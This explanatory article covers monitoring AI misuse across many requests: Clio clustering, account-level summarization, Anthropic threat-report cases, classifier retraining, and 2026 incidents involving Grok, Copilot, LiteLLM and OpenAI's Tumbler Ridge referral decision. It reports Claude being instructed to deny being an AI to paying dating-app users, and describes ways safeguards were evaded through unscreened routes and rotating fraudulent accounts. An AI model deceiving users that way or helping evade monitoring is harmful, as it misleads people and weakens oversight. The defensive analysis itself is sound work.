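Sampling finds individual messages that a guardrail should have blocked, but some harm isn't visible in any single message. For example, a request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

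Evidence that is weak in one request can become strong over many. In general,

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{starting odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

where each $L$ is how many times likelier that request is from a fraudster than from an honest user. Suppose only one account in about 10,000 belongs to a click farm, and each request is 1.1 times likelier from such an account. One request changes almost nothing. A hundred multiply the odds by about 14,000, which makes fraud slightly more likely than not. This overstates the case, because the formula assumes independent requests and an honest tester may also click the same button a hundred times. But it shows why a guardrail that judges each request alone can be right every time and still miss the fraud.

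In 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to find such patterns. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by its topic. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar lists. A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings $e_i$ into groups by choosing centres $c_j$ that make the total squared distance as small as possible:

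$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

A language model names each group, and analysts browse the groups instead of reading conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that price the shop's million requests would have cost about $490.

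One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. A search for identical text might have missed some of the abuse the system found, because the wording varied.

Tamkin and colleagues also used the groups to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, and they compared its average rating for each group with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers flagged harmless advice on CVs and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed sexually explicit text when the request was to translate it. In a group about unconstrained role-play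 on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. These comparisons are more useful for finding possible errors than for measuring error rates, since the rating model can be wrong too and may make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

Using the method for safety investigations reduces privacy. In ordinary use, the system discards small groups and removes any summary that contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limit and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few staff have access. A shop looking for coordinated accounts would also have to choose between privacy and detection, because discarding small groups could hide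 small networks of accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that grouping also cannot find a single extreme request, because a pattern needs many similar conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would probably miss it too, so the guardrail that screens the request itself is the main chance of catching it.

### Examining whole accounts

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a different approach, used for Anthropic's tool that lets a model operate a computer. A model condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then go into one prompt, and the model writes a report on what that user has been doing. The report includes a harm rating and cites particular exchanges, so a reviewer can read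 those and a random selection of others before deciding whether to warn or ban the user.

The model also has instructions to flag harmful behaviour that isn't on its list of harms, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough. The reports on whole accounts are the ones that matter for identifying a click farm. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable too, but give no figure.

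Guru and colleagues found that the number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score (a correlation of 0.27). The account with the maximum score used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built software that let the model carry out many stages of an attack by itself. An alert for callers with many rejections would flag anyone who often triggers the guardrail, including security researchers and the shop's own fraud team, but it could overlook an account like this one.

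Each caller's total should also include requests that the model itself refused. *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from FINOS, a financial-industry software foundation, recommends detecting the model's stock refusals in its output. Input checks may have let these requests through, but taken together, the refusals could be a sign of an attack in progress.

Anthropic's threat reports contain larger examples. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described cases such as a large extortion operation and a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud. Its 2026 successor, which has the same title, covers December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates the second report to 10 September.

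One case in the 2026 report involved more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude, instructed never to admit it, and users paid to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 people who talked to the personas. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Because the model replied in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, a log of rejections would probably have been almost empty.

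The report also shows that one account does not always correspond to one person. An account that wrote a grant application for research on pox viruses was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a summary of its activity would have mixed their behaviour together. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba ran a campaign to copy Claude's abilities through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of fewer than 860 per account, which might not stand out for a business that runs software agents. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

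Anthropic therefore uses metadata to link accounts to an organisation and acts against all of them. It also makes some suspicious accounts verify their identity. The shop could link accounts more simply by grouping rejections by payment card or delivery address as well as by account, though families and offices also share cards and addresses.

The report is Anthropic's own account of cases it chose because they were notable, and Anthropic says they are not typical. The cases show that harm can be spread over millions of ordinary-looking messages, but not how common this is or how many such operations went unnoticed.

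### Changing the policy

Reviewers may find that 600 of the 1,000 wrong rejections came from gardeners. The shop could then let the violence check pass messages about killing plants and pests. Redpanda recommends trying a change in audit mode first. It also suggests adjustments for specific checks, such as lowering the strength of a content filter, checking for fewer types of personal data and giving clearer examples for a forbidden topic.

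Before relaxing a rule, the shop should keep the old version blocking while the new one only records its verdicts. If the new version would let through all 600 gardeners but also 15 abusive messages, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Once the change takes effect, the shop should give the rule a new version number and set new alert thresholds, because the old rejection rate is no longer a fair comparison.

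### Retraining a guardrail on what it rejected

Training the next version of a classifier on the guardrail's own verdicts also teaches it the guardrail's mistakes. Rejected messages are convenient training data because the shop already has them and they come from real customers. But if the shop labels all 4,000 rejections as harmful and all allowed requests as harmless, the training data will contain 1,000 harmless messages marked harmful and about 300 harmful ones marked harmless. The new version would be more likely to block harmless messages from gardeners and to miss the same kinds of harmful messages as before.

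Having people correct the labels fixes only part of this. Even with perfect labels, the 4,000 rejections contain no examples of what the guardrail missed. If 1,900 of them came from one caller, the classifier may mostly learn that person's vocabulary. If Anthropic had retrained its classifiers only on what they flagged, it would have had few examples of the explicit translations they missed.

The random sample of allowed requests supplies some of what is missing. One standard correction gives each example a weight of

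$$w = \frac{1}{\text{probability that a reviewer read it}}$$

Reviewers read every rejection, so each rejection has a weight of 1. They read 10,000 of the 996,000 allowed requests, so each sampled request has a weight of 99.6, and the three misses count as about 299. These weights make the proportions right on average, but a classifier that gives three examples so much weight may just memorise them. It would help more to search the allowed traffic for messages similar to the three, have people label those, and add them to the training set.

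Investigations that don't start from the classifier's verdict are another source of examples. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers and probes after the study of banned accounts. Automated safeguards found some of those accounts, but human investigators also contributed, so the examples probably include behaviour that the classifiers had let through. They still exclude accounts that neither found.

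The shop also has to test the new version on messages it didn't use for training, including a random sample of allowed traffic. If the shop tested only on past rejections, a guardrail that had only become more lenient might look like an improvement, because it would allow more gardeners' messages and nobody would see what else it let through.

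## Incidents in which protection was uneven or warnings went unused

The shop's unscreened batch job is an invented example, but companies with far more users have had similar gaps. In two incidents from early 2026, a protection worked on some routes and not on others. In a third, attackers tampered with the gateway software. In a fourth, a check worked, but the company decided not to pass the warning to the police.

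The companies involved have confirmed the main facts of all four incidents, which makes them good evidence of how protections fail. They can't show how often protections fail, because a gap becomes an incident only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Some gaps probably stay open for years without being noticed or made public.

### Grok's image limits in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X and in a separate app. Around the start of 2026, users were asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and a public outcry followed.

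On 9 January Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. Fortune (2026) reported that this shut out the vast majority of users. But according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the limit applied on X, while the standalone app still made pictures for people without a subscription. TechSpot found that even on X, the limit stopped free users only when they asked in a public reply to Grok, and that they could still edit images elsewhere on X's website and in its mobile app.

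In this incident, anyone who met the new limit could open the other app without a stolen key or technical skill. That ease makes the assumption in the earlier coverage arithmetic, that half of the harmful requests could move to an unscreened route, seem more plausible, though none of these outlets reports how many people switched.

The limit also restricted who could make requests without restricting their content. According to Fortune, its main benefit was that a subscriber with a payment card on file is in theory easier to identify after misusing the feature. Experts, regulators and victims objected that this did not solve the problem.

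*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced restrictions on the content itself. X said the Grok account would stop undressing real people in photographs. It also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where this is illegal, including the UK. TechSpot reported that this second measure covers the Grok account and Grok on X, but did not mention the standalone app.

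The same day, Musk publicly invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation. Public testing like this can reveal failures, but a company can find its unscreened routes more reliably by listing every program that calls the image model. If X and the Grok app call the same model, a check placed directly in front of it would cover both.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can search a worker's emails to answer questions. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using the content of emails with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the policy should work. When asked about an invented project, Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the email's content because of its label.

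In early 2026, Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite an active policy meant to prevent this. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. But sent replies often quote the emails they answer, so Copilot may still have read confidential messages that were protected in the inbox.

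Microsoft acknowledged in a notice to administrators, quoted by Willing in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, that Copilot was processing the labelled messages incorrectly. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that the fault was detected on 21 January. It may have started earlier. Microsoft was still rolling out the repair on 10 February, so some customers went without the protection for nearly three weeks after the fault was known.

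Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the harm was far smaller than in a leak to strangers, since people were mostly reading summaries of emails they had written. But labelled text in these folders still bypassed the policy, which was meant to keep it from Copilot no matter who was asking.

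The Office365ITPros writer had not noticed anything wrong, although Microsoft's notice listed his own organisation as affected. He learned of the fault from a reader's comment, and the repair had arrived by the time he ran his test. A planted test email, like the one in the shop's nightly batch, could have caught the fault, but only if an administrator had put one in every folder, because a test on the inbox alone would have passed throughout.

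### The altered LiteLLM packages in March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects programs to language models from many companies. Some developers build it into a single program, while others run it as a gateway for a whole company. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of it to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions appear to have searched for passwords and secret keys and sent them to an internet address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

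LiteLLM normally publishes new versions through an automated release process, which the attackers seem to have bypassed with stolen credentials. LiteLLM believes the theft began with Trivy, a security scanner that this process used. Attackers had broken into Trivy's maker, Aqua, some weeks earlier. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that it had replaced its credentials but had not revoked all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with one old credential that still worked could have used it to steal the new ones.

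Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm about the malicious code, after it badly disrupted his computer. If the code had run without noticeable effects, people might have taken longer to discover it.

LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better. PyPI puts LiteLLM's usual rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation fetched the newest version.

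Whether a company received the malicious code depended largely on how it installed LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were "unpinned", meaning they fetched the newest version. The official ready-to-run copy of the gateway specified exact versions of its components, so companies that used it were not affected. Some affected companies may not have known they used LiteLLM, because other packages can install it automatically.

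One confirmed victim is Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not confirm this.

On 26 August Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the attack. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), police estimate that the group's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials. The campaign included attacks on many other software projects, so these totals do not measure the harm from the LiteLLM attack alone.

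LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the security company Mandiant and paused releases. On 30 March it published a clean version through a rebuilt release process with isolated environments. It also adopted a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing keys with ones that expire quickly, so a stolen key soon stops working.

PyPI advises users to pin exact versions and to set a "cooldown", which makes an installer ignore any version released too recently, such as within the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both altered versions, but it can also delay urgent repairs. In spring 2026 attackers exploited flaws in LiteLLM's own code. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one flaw was attacked within days of becoming public. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*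 reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks on another. A company that pins its gateway therefore needs a way to let security fixes through early.

### The risk of one shared gateway

A shared gateway gives a company the same checks everywhere, but it also puts the company's keys, prompts and enforcement point in one place. Help Net Security's March article quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype making this point about LiteLLM, which sits between applications and several AI providers. Anyone who compromises LiteLLM can collect secrets for all of those providers without breaking into any of them.

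Suppose the shop has five applications, each with its own key to a model provider, and any installation of gateway software has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The shop can give each application its own installation or use one gateway that holds all five keys:

| | Chance of losing at least one key | Chance of losing all five | Average number of keys lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent installations | 4.9% | About one in ten billion | 0.05 |
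| One shared gateway | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |

The average loss is the same, but the shared gateway fails less often and exposes everything when it does. The five installations would not be independent if they all ran the same software. If all five fetched the newest LiteLLM automatically, one bad version would reach every application, and the shop would take on the gateway's risk without its central screening.

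Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof implies that the gateway should be protected more carefully than the applications behind it. The LiteLLM attack supports this, but it is a poor argument for going back to scattered direct calls. The altered versions changed the gateway's server code. LiteLLM reports theft and does not mention altered verdicts, but someone who can change that code could also disable the checks it runs.

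The shop can limit the damage in advance. Allowing the gateway's server to connect only to approved model providers would make it much harder for malicious code on the server to send stolen keys to an unknown address. Giving each application its own key with a spending limit makes theft less costly and easier to trace. The provider's own screening can stay on in case the gateway's fails. Given Aqua's experience, the shop should also practise revoking all its old keys at once.

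A gateway can also fail without an attack. If it stops, all five applications lose access to their models at once, and staff will be tempted to restore service with direct keys. A second gateway with the same policy removes the need for those keys, but the two gateways should not install updates at the same time.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then took her own life. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to her.

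O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the account had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. According to the AI Incident Database, the chats that OpenAI's tools had flagged described gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

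Accounts of OpenAI's threshold for a referral differ by one word. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent" plan for serious physical harm, while O'Leary's letter and Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* both have "and". A credible plan with no date would be enough for a referral only under the "or" wording. The letter is the most direct source, so OpenAI probably applied the stricter "and" rule.

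OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police about the case, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the AI Incident Database cites. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Its complaint alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leadership declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. No court has tested these claims.

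The check ran and flagged the account, so the failure was neither a bypass nor a miss, and higher recall would not have changed the outcome. The outcome depended on the rule for acting on the flag and on who had the final say when reviewers disagreed.

The ban did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. Banning an account also means the company can no longer monitor someone it has just judged dangerous, unless it recognises them when they come back.

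The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them sooner. DW reports that British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

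### What OpenAI changed

Under OpenAI's newer criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under these rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds.

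The letter says OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so part of the change may predate the shooting. In that case, the new criteria could have caught this account only if someone had applied them to old cases as well as new ones. In Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, from September 2026, the minister's office says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases. Any company that loosens a referral rule should review its past cases immediately, starting with those its reviewers disagreed about.

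Such a review needs the original text, so the shop should treat any threat that reached human review as an open case and keep the text past the 30-day limit. The case record also needs fields that an ordinary rejection doesn't, such as who decided, what the reviewers recommended and why the company did or did not act.

The new rules are voluntary. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in April that OpenAI can reverse them at any time and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more clearly accountable.

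### Whether companies should refer more users to the police

Supporters of wider referral to police argue that a chatbot company may be the only one to see a warning. Nobody can know whether police would have prevented the attack, but without a referral they could not act on what OpenAI had seen. Supporters compare AI companies with therapists, who must in some circumstances warn the potential victims of a credible threat. According to Tom's Hardware, the OpenAI privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed the company to share data with authorities to protect the public.

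Critics doubt that companies can judge threats well enough. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. Chinmayi Sharma, a professor at Fordham University, says AI companies lack the expertise and professional accountability of therapists, who are trained and can lose their licences. She also warns that biased tools could flag minority groups more often.

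A wrong referral can do harm. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrive unannounced. People who fear being reported may also stop talking to chatbots about their mental health, including some who were never a danger to anyone.

The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has published. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 300 million users and 30 of them are planning an attack. An automated check with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% flags 27 of the 30, along with about 30,000 other people. Human reviewers who read the flagged chats refer 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users under a strict rule. Under a looser rule, they refer 95% of the planners and 5% of the others.

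| Referral rule | Planners referred | Others referred | Planners not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 | 300 | 8 |
| Looser | 26 | 1,500 | 4 |

The looser rule finds about four more planners but also reports 1,200 more people to the police who were planning nothing, or about 300 for each extra planner. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do next. A chance to prevent a massacre might justify 300 phone calls to check on people's welfare, but 300 armed visits would be much harder to defend.

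Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer quoted by TechCentral.ie, argues that mandatory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. This privacy objection is serious for a law that would make every company scan for threats, but it is weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already scanned the chats and sent them to human reviewers. Telling the police intrudes further, but only on the few accounts that reviewers consider dangerous, so a looser rule for reporting those accounts is easier to justify than more scanning.

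The law is unsettled. Bryan Choi, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told TechCentral.ie that a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient, which makes it hard to hold a company liable for staying silent. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that British Columbia's lawsuit relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. At least 37 other lawsuits over the shooting are under way in the United States.

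Some people propose an independent body that would set reporting rules and assess threats without revealing who the users are. This would take the final decision away from a company that may be worried about its reputation. The body would need to work quickly, and someone would eventually have to identify the user to the police.

For now, outsiders can see little of how OpenAI makes these decisions. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and its applications' interactions with the attacker. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 30 October, the company said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement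 Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many referrals led police to a real danger and how many concerned harmless users, such as novelists, outsiders can't judge whether the new threshold is too low or still too high.
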